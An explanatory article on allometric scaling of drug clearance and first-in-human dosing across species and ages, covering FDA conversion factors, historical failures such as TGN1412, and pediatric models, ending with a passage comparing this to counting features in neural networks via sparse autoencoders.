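When a fitted exponent is high, the line tends to predict too high a clearance in humans. In 1996 Iftekhar Mahmood and John Balian proposed a set of corrections for this problem, known as the rule of exponents. Mahmood describes the cut-offs as follows:

| Fitted exponent | What to do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.55 | Expect the prediction to be too low |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | Use the line as it is |
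| 0.71 to 1.0 | Correct for maximum lifespan |
| Above 1.0 | Correct for brain weight |
| Above 1.3 | Expect that even the brain-weight correction may fail |

To correct for lifespan, a pharmacologist multiplies each species' clearance by its maximum lifespan, fits a line to the products, reads off the value at 70 kg and divides by the maximum human lifespan. The brain-weight correction works the same way. Humans live much longer and have much larger brains than other mammals of their size, so the final division lowers the predicted clearance. Mahmood and Balian reported errors of no more than 30% when they matched each drug to the right method.

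The asthma drug theophylline is a standard example of allometric scaling predicting human clearance reasonably well without any correction. Its exponent falls between 0.55 and 0.70.

Huadong Tang and Michael Mayersohn found a weakness in these corrections, which Mallillin and colleagues summarize. Each correction amounts to multiplying the ordinary prediction by a constant, and the constant depends only on which species are in the study. The reason is that logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

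log(clearance × lifespan) = log(clearance) + log(lifespan)

The least-squares line for a sum is the sum of the two separate lines. The corrected prediction is therefore

ordinary prediction × (lifespan that the animals' line predicts at 70 kg / actual human lifespan)

The fraction doesn't depend on the drug, so any two drugs studied in the same species at the same weights get the same correction. The brain-weight correction lowers the prediction further than the lifespan correction does, by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.9 depending on the species.

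Adding or removing a species can therefore change both the fitted line and the size of the correction. It can also move the exponent across a cut-off, so that a different correction applies. In the worked example, the exponent of 0.60 needs no correction. Without the mouse, it drops to 0.44, and a pharmacologist following the rule would suspect that the prediction was too low.

The rule of exponents made the prediction for NP-011 worse. Its exponent of 0.703 was at the boundary, and Lee and colleagues took the rule to require a lifespan correction, which raised the overestimate of exposure from 1.6–2.0 times to 2.4–2.9 times. They also cite an analysis of 199 drugs in which about 45% of half-life predictions were off by more than a factor of two with simple allometry, and about 44% with the rule of exponents.

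Hu and Hayton's simulation suggests why the corrections sometimes help even though they have no clear biological basis. Suppose a drug's true exponent is 0.75 but noisy data produce a fitted exponent of 1.1. If the line is about right for a 750 g animal, it will overpredict clearance in a 70 kg human almost fivefold. Steep lines will often be steep partly because of noise, so almost any method that lowers their predictions will tend to improve them. Moving the fitted exponent part of the way back towards 0.75 would do the same without needing data on lifespans or brains.

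### Making concentration curves coincide

Clearance is a single number, but researchers planning a trial also want to know how a drug's concentration will change from hour to hour. In 1970 Robert Dedrick and colleagues found that they could make the concentration curves for different species coincide. According to Mahmood, they used data on methotrexate, a cancer drug, from five mammal species.

Their method follows from the usual exponents. If the body removes a constant fraction of a drug per hour, the concentration at time t after an injection is

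C = (dose / V) × e^(−(CL/V) × t)

where V is the volume of distribution and CL is the clearance. Now suppose that V = vW and CL = cW^0.75, where v and c are the same for every species. Dividing the concentration by the dose per kilogram gives

C / (dose/W) = (1/v) × e^(−(c/v) × t/W^0.25)

Body weight now appears on the right side of the equation only in t/W^0.25, which Dedrick and colleagues called "equivalent time". If the horizontal axis shows equivalent time instead of ordinary time, animals of every size share one curve. Ten minutes in a 20 g mouse correspond to about 77 minutes in a 70 kg human.

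The curves separate again if a drug doesn't follow these exponents. Mahmood and a colleague tried the method on three other drugs and found that equivalent time predicted human concentrations poorly, probably because the exponent for half-life is often not 0.25.

Toshihiro Wajima and colleagues avoided this assumption in 2004 by dividing time in each species by its measured V/CL, the average time a drug molecule spends in the body. In another invented example from Mallillin and colleagues, this time is 16.7 minutes in a mouse and 38.9 minutes in a dog, and the rescaled curves nearly coincide. The shared curve gives the shape of the human curve, but converting it back into hours requires a prediction of human clearance and volume, so any error in the predicted clearance carries over into the timing.

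### From a safe dose in rats to a first dose in people

If researchers know what exposure is safe, they can multiply it by the predicted clearance to get the dose that should produce that exposure. For healthy adult volunteers, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a simpler method in *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics* (2005). This method scales the dose itself and doesn't use clearance.

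The FDA's reason is that companies rarely have enough animal data to build a reliable model before the first human trial. Humans may also absorb or break down the drug differently than animals do, and the harm may come from an unidentified breakdown product.

The method starts with the no observed adverse effect level, which is the highest dose that causes no significant increase in harmful effects compared with untreated animals. A biologically important harm counts even if it isn't statistically significant, but harmless effects, such as the drug's intended effect, don't count.

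The next step converts this dose into a human equivalent dose. Suppose that equally harmful total doses grow as W^b. Then the dose per kilogram grows as W^(b−1), which gives

human dose per kg = animal dose per kg × (W(animal) / W(human))^(1−b)

The FDA assumes that equally harmful doses are proportional to body surface area, so b = 0.67 and the exponent in this formula is 0.33. For common laboratory species, it provides fixed conversion factors based on measured surface areas. A 150 g rat has a surface area of 0.025 m², or 6 kg of body weight per square metre. A 60 kg human has 1.62 m², or 37 kg per square metre. To find the human dose per kilogram that gives the same dose per square metre, researchers divide the rat's dose per kilogram by 37/6, or about 6.2.

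The final step divides the result by a safety factor, normally 10. For a drug that causes no harm in rats at 50 mg/kg, the whole calculation is:

1. 50 mg/kg ÷ 6.2 = 8.1 mg/kg, the human equivalent dose.
2. 8.1 mg/kg ÷ 10 = 0.81 mg/kg, the maximum recommended starting dose.
3. For a person weighing 60 kg, this is about 48 mg, or 49 mg with the unrounded ratio of 37/6.

The fixed factor is exact only for rats of 150 g, but for rats between 80 g and 270 g it gives a human dose within 20% of the one based on the animal's actual weight. This error is small compared with the gap between doses in a toxicity study, which is often a factor of two.

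When toxicologists have tested several species, they normally use the one that gives the lowest human equivalent dose. Mallillin and colleagues give an example in which the highest harmless doses are 100 mg/kg in mice, 50 in rats, 20 in dogs and 15 in monkeys. The human equivalents are 8.1, 8.1, 10.8 and 4.9 mg/kg, so the monkey result would limit the first dose to about 29 mg for a 60 kg person. Researchers can choose another species if they have evidence that it predicts human harm better.

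The safety factor allows for problems that the conversion can't capture. People may be more sensitive to the drug than animals are, and animals can't report symptoms such as headaches. The customary factor is ten, which the FDA did not derive from data. The FDA recommends a larger factor if the harm is severe, irreversible or hard to detect early, or if no drug that acts on the same target has been tested in people. It accepts a smaller one for drugs from a well-understood class.

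Once researchers have the maximum starting dose, they should compare it with the dose at which the drug is likely to start working. Some drugs, such as those that prevent blood clotting, are dangerous when their intended effect is too strong.

Surface-area scaling doesn't suit every drug. For example, the FDA recommends scaling by weight for very large proteins injected into the blood, and by concentration or amount at the application site for drugs that cause harm only there.

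### Why the FDA kept an exponent of 0.67

Surface-area scaling became standard after studies of cancer drugs in 1966 and 1970 found that, per square metre of body surface, the highest doses patients could tolerate matched toxic doses in animals. Later analyses of the same drugs found that an exponent of 0.75 fitted better. The FDA acknowledged this in 2005 but kept the surface-area exponent of 0.67.

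It gave four reasons. First, toxicologists and pharmacologists already used surface area widely. Second, the FDA had long experience of setting safe doses this way, and the calculation was easy. Third, the evidence that 0.75 fits better came from the highest tolerable doses of cancer drugs, and there were no comparable data on the highest harmless doses of drugs in general. Fourth, 0.67 gives a lower, more cautious starting dose.

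Averaged over the usual range of body weights, an exponent of 0.75 would raise the human equivalent dose calculated from mice by 88%, from rats by 57%, from monkeys by 27% and from dogs by 17%. In the rat example, the first dose would rise from about 47 mg to about 74 mg, using the FDA's averages instead of its standard factor. The effect is largest for mice, but companies don't often use mice for the toxicity studies that support a first human trial.

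This is a sensible choice for a starting dose, because a dose that is too high may hurt a healthy volunteer, while one that is too low only means the trial needs a few more steps to reach a useful dose. But the choice is not good evidence that 0.67 is the exponent that best describes toxicity.

The guidance is still in force, although companies may use other methods if they can justify them. The FDA's website listed it as final in August 2026, and Mallillin and colleagues use the same conversion factors and tenfold safety factor in their July 2026 review.

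### The elephant Tusko

A much-repeated story about the danger of scaling doses by weight comes from Oklahoma City in 1962. Two psychiatrists, Louis Jolyon West and Chester Pierce, and a zoo veterinarian, Warren Thomas, wanted to study musth, a period of aggression in male elephants, and thought LSD might bring it on. They gave the drug to Tusko, an Asian elephant weighing just under 3 tonnes (Whitfield, 2006, *In the Beat of a Heart*).

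Cats and monkeys need at least ten times as much LSD per kilogram as humans for a similar effect. The three men settled on 0.1 mg/kg, which seemed cautious compared with the doses those animals needed, and injected Tusko with 297 mg on 3 August. Within five minutes he collapsed and had a prolonged seizure. Whitfield writes that Tusko died an hour and 40 minutes after the injection, but the clock times he gives, 8:00 and 10:40, are two hours and 40 minutes apart. The researchers also gave Tusko massive doses of anticonvulsants, which may also have contributed to his death.

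Whitfield blames the failure to allow for the slower metabolism of large animals, and calculates that scaling from cats by metabolic rate would have given 80 mg. With an exponent of 0.75 and a 4 kg cat, the figure is even lower, at about 57 mg. But the choice of species made a bigger difference than the choice of exponent. A dose of 0.1 mg is enough to make a person delirious for several hours, and scaling up from a 70 kg human gives far smaller amounts:

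| Starting point | Scaled in proportion to weight | Scaled with an exponent of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, 0.1 mg/kg | 297 mg | 57 mg |
| Human, 0.1 mg in total | 4.2 mg | 1.7 mg |

Scaling by weight made the cat-based dose about five times too high. Starting from the cat instead of the human made the dose about 34 times higher with an exponent of 0.75, and 70 times higher with scaling by weight. The researchers could not have determined from any exponent whether an elephant's sensitivity to LSD was closer to a cat's or a person's. A tenfold safety factor would have given some protection, reducing the dose scaled from the cat by surface area from about 34 mg to 3.4 mg.

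## When body weight fails to predict clearance or harm

The choice of species contributed more to Tusko's overdose than the choice of exponent did, and many of the worst predictions in drug development have a similar explanation. Two animals of the same weight may bind a drug differently in their blood, break it down with different enzymes, or react differently to the same concentration.

It is useful to separate these causes because pharmacologists can detect some of them before anyone takes the drug, often with only a sample of human blood or a dish of human cells. Researchers who wanted to scale up findings from small neural networks would need an equivalent test, such as an easy measurement on the large network that shows whether the small ones are a fair guide to it.

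### Drugs that bind tightly to human plasma

Some of the drug in plasma binds to proteins, and only the free drug can easily enter liver cells or pass through the kidney's filters. The free share is called the fraction unbound. If it is 10% in rats and 0.1% in humans, then at the same total concentration human organs have access to a hundredth as much of the drug.

How much this affects clearance depends on how efficiently the liver removes the drug. A standard formula, the well-stirred model, treats the liver as one evenly mixed compartment:

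clearance = Q × fu × CLint / (Q + fu × CLint)

Here Q is the liver's blood flow, fu is the fraction of drug unbound, and CLint is the intrinsic clearance, the rate at which the enzymes would clear free drug if blood flow set no limit. Suppose Q is 1,500 mL/min. If fu × CLint is 15,000 mL/min, clearance is about 1,360 mL/min, and a tenfold drop in fu lowers it only to 750 mL/min. If fu × CLint is 15 mL/min, clearance is also about 15 mL/min, and a tenfold drop in fu lowers it about tenfold. A difference in binding therefore has the largest proportional effect on the clearance of drugs that the liver removes slowly.

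An extreme example is UCN-01, an experimental cancer drug. Tang and Mayersohn (2006), in *On the observed large interspecies overprediction of human clearance ("vertical allometry")*, calculated that simple allometry overpredicted its human clearance about 5,000-fold. The rule of exponents, which corrects predictions from steep lines, still overpredicted it about 1,750-fold. Pharmacologists call a very large overprediction of human clearance vertical allometry.

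Tang and Mayersohn had proposed an equation that takes binding into account:

human clearance (mL/min) = 33.35 × (a / R)^0.77

where a is the coefficient of the line fitted to the animals and R is the fraction unbound in rats divided by the fraction unbound in humans. For the invented drug with a coefficient of 8.5, the equation gives about 173 mL/min if binding is the same in both species. If the drug is ten times as free in rats, it gives about 29.

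The fitted exponent doesn't appear in this equation, so part of its advantage may come from ignoring a noisy slope.

For UCN-01, the equation improved on the rule of exponents by a factor of about 20, but its prediction was still nearly 90 times too high. Tang and Mayersohn expected that measuring the fraction unbound in human plasma more accurately would improve the result. That fraction is difficult to measure when almost all of a drug is bound, since reading 0.02% instead of 0.01% doubles the estimate of free drug.

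The equation was more accurate for reboxetine, an antidepressant. Simple allometry predicted about 15 times the true human clearance. Before seeing any binding data, Tang and Mayersohn predicted that R would be above 5. The manufacturer's measurements then showed that 17% of the drug was free in rats and 2% in humans, a ratio of 8.5. With this ratio, the equation predicted about twice the true clearance.

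An overprediction of clearance caused by binding can be less dangerous than it looks. Suppose the liver removes a drug slowly and the species differ only in binding. A dosing rate based on the animals will eventually produce a much higher total concentration in humans than expected, but the concentration of free drug, which is usually what acts on the body, will be about as predicted.

### Which drugs scale well

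In *A global examination of allometric scaling for predicting human drug clearance* (2006), Tang and Mayersohn used published data on 138 compounds to compare how accurate predictions were for different types of drug.

| Predicted more accurately | Predicted less accurately |
|---|---|
| Proteins (10 compounds) | Other chemicals (102) |
| Drugs excreted in urine or bile (33) | Drugs that the body breaks down (57) |
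| Drugs that the liver clears quickly (11) | Drugs that the liver clears slowly (29) |

The 17 drugs that the liver clears at an intermediate rate fell between the two groups in the last row. The well-stirred model accounts for this pattern because clearance of a rapidly removed drug approaches liver blood flow, which changes fairly regularly with body size, while clearance of a slowly removed drug depends on binding and enzymes, which may not change as regularly. Every prediction in the collection that was more than 11 times the true value was for a drug with very low human clearance.

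Tang and Mayersohn suggested two warning signs of such errors. One is a fraction unbound more than five times as high in rats as in humans. The other is a calculated log P above 2, which means the drug is more than 100 times as concentrated in octanol, an oily solvent, as in water when the two are in contact. Elimination by metabolism is a further reason to suspect an error. They described these as potential rules based on a qualitative analysis, so testing them on other drugs would be fairer than testing them on the drugs used to derive them. Both signs are easy to check, since the first requires only plasma samples and the second only the drug's chemical structure.

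Drugs that leave the body unchanged through the kidneys scale better than drugs eliminated by the liver because filtration works similarly in all mammals. Jansen, Pou Casellas and colleagues (2020), in *Humans are animals, but are animals human enough?*, examined 20 of these kidney-excreted drugs. They fixed the exponent at 0.75, drew a line through the human measurements and compared each animal's clearance with the value on the line at its weight. Data from most species predicted human clearance well, but predictions from rats were significantly too high. They also cite an earlier analysis in which the average error was 1.8-fold for drugs excreted by the kidneys and more than threefold for drugs eliminated by the liver.

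The problem with rats seems more likely to come from how their kidneys handle some drugs than from the exponent. Hu and Hayton found an exponent of 0.65 for drugs cleared mainly by the kidneys. If that is correct, using 0.75 would make a prediction from rats about 1.7 times too high, but it would make predictions from mice even worse.

### Missing enzymes and different transporters

A missing enzyme can make a drug's half-life in one species very different from what body weight predicts, as with aspirin in cats. Aspirin's plasma half-life ranges from 0.8 hours in ruminants to 37.5 hours in cats, according to EMEA's *Acetylsalicylic Acid, Sodium Acetylsalicylate, Acetylsalicylic Acid DL-Lysine and Carbasalate Calcium* (1999), a report from what is now the European Medicines Agency. The usual exponent of 0.25 predicts a half-life about 3.3 times as long in a 500 kg cow as in a 4 kg cat. Instead,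 it is about 47 times as long in the cat, so the prediction is wrong by a factor of more than 150.

Body weight also fails to predict how clearance differs between dogs and cattle. When researchers injected both species with the same dose per kilogram, the half-life was about six hours in dogs and 37 minutes in cattle, partly because the drug has a smaller volume of distribution in cattle. Combining the half-lives and volumes that EMEA reports gives a clearance per kilogram about 5.5 times as high in cattle as in dogs, although allometry predicts a lower value in the larger animal.

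Cats remove aspirin slowly because they can't easily perform glucuronidation, in which the liver attaches a sugar acid to a drug so that the drug dissolves in water and leaves the body. Most mammals use the enzyme UGT1A6 to do this to aspirin and similar chemicals. For *Evolution of a Major Drug Metabolizing Enzyme Defect in the Domestic Cat* (2011), Shrestha, Reed and colleagues sequenced part of the UGT1A6 gene in 18 kinds of cat, including lions, tigers and cheetahs. All 18 had the same four disabling mutations, which arose between about 11 and 36 million years ago.

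A lion weighs roughly 40 times as much as a domestic cat but has the same defect, while even dogs as small as a cat have a working gene. Ancestry, rather than size, therefore predicts this trait. Outside the cat family, Shrestha and colleagues found disabling mutations only in the brown hyena and the northern elephant seal. All the affected species eat mainly meat, so they may have had little need for an enzyme that removes plant toxins. This remains a hypothesis, because many other meat-eaters have kept the gene.

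*Comparative Veterinary Psychopharmacology in Dogs and Cats*, a 2026 review, states that the metabolic defect in cats matters only for drugs that depend on the affected pathways. A general rule that cats remove drugs slowly would therefore be a poor replacement for the allometric law. For the experimental drug EC1728, cats had much higher clearance than dogs. Dogs have metabolic defects too, such as the lack of N-acetyltransferase 2, an enzyme that modifies several common medicines in humans.

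A species may also have the right enzymes but move the drug into the liver at a different speed. Many drugs enter liver cells through transporters, proteins in the cell membrane that carry particular molecules across. Mallillin and colleagues give the examples of bosentan, which treats high blood pressure in the lungs, and rosuvastatin, which lowers cholesterol. Uptake by transporters determines how fast the liver removes bosentan and largely determines how much rosuvastatin is in the blood. People who inherit a less active form of one transporter have markedly more rosuvastatin in their blood, so its clearance can differ greatly between two people of the same weight.

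Kidneys also have transporters, which differ between species. Jansen and colleagues note that rodent kidneys use the organic cation transporters OCT1 and OCT2, while human and monkey kidneys use OCT2 and OCT3. The diabetes drug metformin leaves the body largely through OCT2 and related transporters, so it is harder to scale than a drug that the kidneys only filter.

Mallillin and colleagues also cite benoxaprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug withdrawn in 1982 after deaths among elderly patients. They argue that scaling by weight could not have predicted its half-life of 20 to 30 hours in young adults, because its half-life in rats and dogs was under ten hours. The figures don't fully support this. With an exponent of 0.25, a half-life of six hours in a 250 g rat scales to about 25 hours in a 70 kg human, though six hours in a 10 kg dog scales to only about 10. The elderly patients are stronger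 evidence, because the drug's half-life in them reached 100 hours or more, although they weighed much the same as the young adults.

### Clearance that changes with the dose

Allometry assumes that a drug has one clearance in each species. This is untrue if the process that removes the drug can become saturated. An enzyme that works at a maximum rate Vmax, and at half that rate when the concentration is Km, gives

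clearance = Vmax / (Km + C)

where C is the drug's concentration. At low concentrations clearance is nearly constant, but at C = Km it has already halved. The epilepsy drug phenytoin behaves this way at ordinary doses, so a small increase in dose can raise its concentration sharply. An animal study at one dose can't show how phenytoin will behave at another.

The clearance of antibody drugs saturates in a different way. Cells slowly break down all antibodies, though a receptor called FcRn returns many of them to the blood intact. An antibody also binds to its target, and cells may absorb and destroy the two together. At low doses this second route can account for most of the clearance. At high doses the antibody occupies nearly all of the target, so most of the clearance comes from the slower breakdown that FcRn regulates. Clearance then barely changes with dose, and pharmacologists say the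 dose is in the linear range.

Mahmood (2021), in *A Single Animal Species-Based Prediction of Human Clearance and First-in-Human Dose*, tested fixed exponents on antibodies, using only doses in the linear range. Each prediction started from a single species. The table shows the share of antibodies whose predicted human clearance was within a factor of two of the measured value, and the average ratio of predicted to measured clearance at two of the exponents:

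| Species | Antibodies | Within twofold, exponent 0.85 | Average ratio, exponent 0.85 | Average ratio, exponent 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 23 | 78% | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Rat | 21 | 95% | 1.1 | 0.63 |
| Monkey | 25 | 92% | 0.89 | 0.66 |

With an exponent of 0.75, predictions of human antibody clearance from mice were almost three times too low on average. The choice of exponent mattered less for predictions from monkeys, which are closer to humans in weight. Any exponent from 0.75 to 0.90 gave predictions within a factor of two of the observed clearance for 92% of the antibodies.

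These results help to reconcile two opposing claims about therapeutic proteins. Mallillin and colleagues describe them as the most striking modern success of allometry, while Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Physiologically Constrained Deep Learning in Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling*, write that simple allometry mispredicts the clearance of proteins and antibodies several-fold. Both can be right, because scaling works well with a suitable exponent and doses high enough to saturate the target, but poorly with the default exponent of 0.75 or at low doses.

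The best exponent also depends on the target. In one set of studies that Mahmood summarizes, scaling from monkeys required an average exponent of 0.79 for antibodies against dissolved targets (range 0.62 to 0.98) and 0.96 for antibodies against targets on cell membranes (range 0.67 to 1.13). The ranges are wide and largely overlap, so an average exponent can be useful for a whole class of antibodies but a poor guide to any one of them.

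### The same exposure with a different effect

Even if researchers could predict clearance perfectly, they would know only how much drug will be in the body, not whether it will cause harm. In 2006, researchers gave six healthy volunteers TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells. The dose was 1/500 of the highest dose that had caused no harm in cynomolgus monkeys. All six volunteers developed a cytokine storm, a life-threatening release of immune signaling molecules.

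The scaling arithmetic was correct. The FDA recommends scaling very large injected proteins by weight, which, even with its usual tenfold safety factor, would have allowed 50 times the dose the volunteers received. Mallillin and colleagues attribute the disaster to a difference in immune cells. TGN1412 acts on a receptor called CD28, which is distributed differently in humans and monkeys on one group of these cells, effector memory T cells. The monkeys could therefore tolerate large doses of a drug that was dangerous to people in small doses.

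The European Medicines Agency revised its guidance after the trial. For high-risk biological drugs, companies now start from the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people. They estimate it from tests on human cells or tissues, for example by finding the concentration that produces 10% of the maximum effect. If that concentration is 0.1 mg per litre for an antibody, the dose needed to reach it is about 0.3 mg, because just after injection an antibody is mostly in the plasma, and an adult has about 3 litres of plasma. If scaling from animals gives a higher starting dose, the company uses the MABEL dose.

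A MABEL is reliable only if the cell test behind it reproduces the response that matters, but it does use evidence from the right species. The revised guidance also favours treating one volunteer before the others, so that an unexpected reaction harms fewer people.

Other drugs have caused harm for similar reasons. In a 1993 trial of fialuridine, an antiviral drug, five patients died and two needed liver transplants. The drug damages mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, and only in humans does a transporter carry it into them. Earlier animal studies had not revealed the danger. Thalidomide caused limb defects in an estimated 10,000 babies between 1957 and 1961, after safety tests in rodents, which, unlike rabbits and primates, are largely resistant to this effect. Regulators now expect companies to test for birth defects in two species, usually a rodent and a non-rodent.

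### Growth and maturity in children

Scaling from adults to children avoids differences between species, but children are smaller than adults and also have less mature livers and kidneys. In the first months of life, their maturity changes even faster than their weight.

Wang, Peeters and colleagues (2012), in *A Bodyweight-Dependent Allometric Exponent for Scaling Clearance Across the Human Life-Span*, studied this with propofol, an anaesthetic. They combined seven earlier studies of 174 people, from premature newborns weighing as little as 0.68 kg to adults of up to 123 kg. In each of their four models, clearance was proportional to (W/70)^k, and the models differed in how they set k. The table gives the typical error in the clearance that each model predicted from weight, as a percentage of the group's average clearance:

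| How the model sets k | Newborns | Infants | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.75 | 160% | 63% | 32% | 24% | 24% |
| Two statistical groups, with k of 0.68 and 1.32 | 149% | 41% | 26% | 53% | 26% |
| 1.68 below 16.5 kg and 0.61 above | 61% | 53% | 26% | 30% | 21% |
| Falls smoothly from 1.35 at zero weight to 0.56 from about 10 kg | 49% | 40% | 23% | 27% | 20% |

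The fixed exponent was adequate for adolescents and adults but poor for the youngest, for whom its estimates could be too high or too low. For a newborn weighing 2.9 kg, it gives a clearance of about 174 mL/min, while the final version of the smoothly changing model gives about 49. For an infant weighing 8.9 kg, the fixed exponent gives about 400 and the changing model about 640. Changing the fixed exponent to reduce one of these errors would increase the other.

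The two models that divide people into groups have a practical drawback, because a child near the boundary can get two very different predictions. The smooth model avoids this with the equation

k = k₀ − k_max × W^γ / (k₅₀^γ + W^γ)

where k₀ is the exponent at a theoretical weight of zero and k_max is the total amount by which it falls. Half of the fall has happened at the weight k₅₀, which is about 3.8 kg, and γ sets how abrupt the change is.

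Because k changes with weight, it is no longer the slope of the log-log curve. Between 2.9 and 8.9 kg, weight triples and the predicted clearance rises about 13-fold, so the average slope is about 2.3. No theory of body size predicts a slope this steep. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is the main enzyme that removes propofol, UGT1A9, which continues to develop until about age two. They had no enzyme measurements to test this, and they had not yet tried the model on a new group of patients.

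Other researchers keep the exponent at 0.75 and multiply by a separate term for maturation. For filtration by the kidneys, *Advancing Pediatric Dose Scaling* gives this term as

maturation = PMA^h / (TM₅₀^h + PMA^h)

PMA is postmenstrual age, counted from the mother's last period before the pregnancy. TM₅₀ is the PMA at which size-adjusted function reaches half its adult level, and h sets the steepness of the curve. For kidney filtration, TM₅₀ is about 47.7 weeks, roughly two months after a full-term birth.

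An adult's kidneys filter about 120 mL of plasma a minute. Scaling that by size alone gives a rough prediction of 13 mL/min for a 3.5 kg newborn, but the true figure is 2 to 4 mL/min. If h is 3.4, the maturation term is about 0.35 at 40 weeks and lowers the prediction to about 4.5 mL/min.

Researchers disagree about why allometry fails in newborns. *Advancing Pediatric Dose Scaling* argues that allometry is a valid way to account for size at every age, and that it fails in newborns only because it lacks a term for maturation. Wang and colleagues object that a child's age and weight rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. If 0.75 is the wrong exponent for size, the maturation term will absorb the error. They also point out that this term never exceeds 1, so it can lower predictions for newborns but can't correct predictions that are too low for infants.

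The defence of allometry rests partly on how the equation is written, since any clearance curve can be expressed as W^0.75 multiplied by another term. Separating the two terms still helps to distinguish patients of the same weight. A premature baby and an older, undernourished baby may both weigh 2.5 kg but have kidneys at very different stages of development. A model based only on weight must give them the same clearance, but adding a maturation term allows it to account for the difference.

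Infants also differ from adults in some of the ways that species differ from one another. Newborns have only about half the adult concentration of alpha-1-acid glycoprotein, a plasma protein that binds drugs, so a larger fraction of some drugs stays unbound. Over the first year or two, the adult enzyme CYP3A4 replaces CYP3A7, a form common before birth. Organs and enzymes mature at different speeds, so a correction for kidney filtration won't work for a drug that the liver breaks down. *Advancing Pediatric Dose Scaling* describes a fixed exponent as a reasonable first approximation for many drugs from about age two.

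### Models built from organs and enzymes

Mallillin and colleagues regard allometry as a starting hypothesis to check against other evidence. They recommend choosing the method by the drug's mechanism and the stakes of the decision, so a drug that the kidneys simply filter may need little more than an allometric line. If the drug depends on a transporter or a saturable enzyme, researchers should measure that process and include it in a model.

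One way to predict human clearance is to use human liver cells. If a million of these cells in a dish clear a drug at 0.01 mL/min, the roughly 200 billion in an adult liver would have an intrinsic clearance of 2,000 mL/min. If 1% of the drug is free in human plasma, the well-stirred model predicts a clearance of about 20 mL/min. If 10% were free, as in rat plasma, the prediction would be about 176 mL/min. The calculation uses the human binding measurement directly, and body weight matters only through the size and blood flow of the liver.

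A physiologically based model extends this approach to the whole body. It represents the organs as compartments connected by the bloodstream. The amount of drug in each organ changes according to

rate of change = inflow − outflow − elimination

Inflow to an organ is its blood flow multiplied by the drug's concentration in the arriving blood. Outflow depends on how strongly the drug concentrates in the organ's tissue relative to blood. Elimination is zero in organs that don't remove the drug. A computer solves the equations for all the organs together and produces a curve of the drug's concentration over time.

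Zhang and Xu divide the model's inputs into those that describe the body, including organ volumes, blood flows and enzyme levels, and those that describe the drug, including its binding and how quickly enzymes act on it. To move from an adult to a child, a researcher replaces the adult's organ and enzyme values with a child's and keeps the same equations. According to Zhang and Xu, these models predict children's clearance better than simple allometry, especially below the age of two.

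The weakness of physiological models is the number of inputs they need. Researchers can't measure many of these directly in people, and several combinations of values may fit the same blood samples equally well. The extra detail also doesn't always improve predictions. Mahmood compared a small physiological model of antibody clearance with scaling by body weight using a fixed exponent of 0.85. The model used the weights and blood flows of the liver and kidneys, along with the flow of lymph, the fluid that drains from tissues. It predicted clearance within a factor of two for 74% of antibodies when scaling from mice, 90% from rats and 92% from monkeys, which was no better than the exponent. None of its inputs describes how the antibody binds to its target, so they added little information beyond body weight.

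Physiologically based models nevertheless supported regulatory decisions in most approvals of novel drugs between 2019 and 2023, according to an analysis cited by Mallillin and colleagues. Much of that use concerns drug interactions, where a model can start from existing human data. A model that replaces a clinical study faces much stricter review.

Researchers have also begun to use machine learning to model scaling relationships. Some models predict human clearance from a drug's chemical structure and laboratory measurements. Their predictions are typically off by a factor of about 2.1 to 2.5, which Zhang and Xu describe as matching conventional allometry. Other models replace the fixed exponent with a neural network that learns how drug handling changes with size and age. One of these, Neural Allometry, is part of a larger framework that its developers have tested only on synthetic data.

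Zhang and Xu stress that learned scaling rules tend to fail outside the range of their training data, and a new kind of drug or a premature baby is likely to be outside that range. A network that fits smooth curves may also blur abrupt changes, such as the rapid rise in kidney filtration in the first weeks of life. Building known physiology into the network helps rule out impossible answers, but it doesn't guarantee that the network has learned the true mechanism, because a different relationship may fit the training data just as well.

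In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out its animal testing requirements for antibodies and some other drugs, in favour of computer models and tests on human cells and tissues. The case for using fewer monkeys to predict antibody clearance is fairly strong. Rats did about as well as monkeys in Mahmood's comparison, and another study he cites concluded that mice engineered to carry human FcRn could replace monkeys. Predicting harm is more difficult, because a mouse that clears an antibody at the right speed may still have immune cells that respond differently from a person's.

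## Feature count: how many features a network of a given size holds

Nobody can yet measure the number of features in a neural network directly, as a pharmacologist can measure a rat's drug clearance without knowing anything about other species. Researchers instead count the latents in a sparse autoencoder, but the result depends heavily on the autoencoder's size and training, so existing counts reflect the autoencoders more than the networks.

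### Three meanings of "feature count"

"Feature count" can mean the number of features the network represents, the number of latents in the dictionary a researcher chose, or the number of latents still in use after training. Only the first is a property of the network, and researchers cannot observe it directly.

The size of a dictionary and the number of latents in use can be far apart. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's mid-sized model. They called a latent dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied the same cut-off to a dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4:

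| Network | Latents in the dictionary | Dead | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 32 times as many latents as the smallest and about 11 times as many in use, which gives an exponent of 0.70 for latents in use against dictionary size. Both dictionaries describe the same network, so this exponent doesn't show how many features a larger network would hold.

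The table is also no evidence that GPT-4 has more features than Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues kept so many latents alive by changing the starting values and training dead latents to reduce the remaining error. Without these measures, up to 90% of the latents died in their tests. The cut-off for counting a latent as dead also affects the total, because a latent for a concept that appears once in 50 million tokens will usually look dead.

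The number of latents in use can grow even more slowly when there is little data. *ELROND* (2026) describes dictionaries trained on 50,000 samples from an image-generating model, all for the concept "monster". As the dictionary grew from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, the number in use rose only from 1,497 to 9,228, an exponent of 0.52. The samples may have been too similar to provide enough distinct features for the larger dictionaries.

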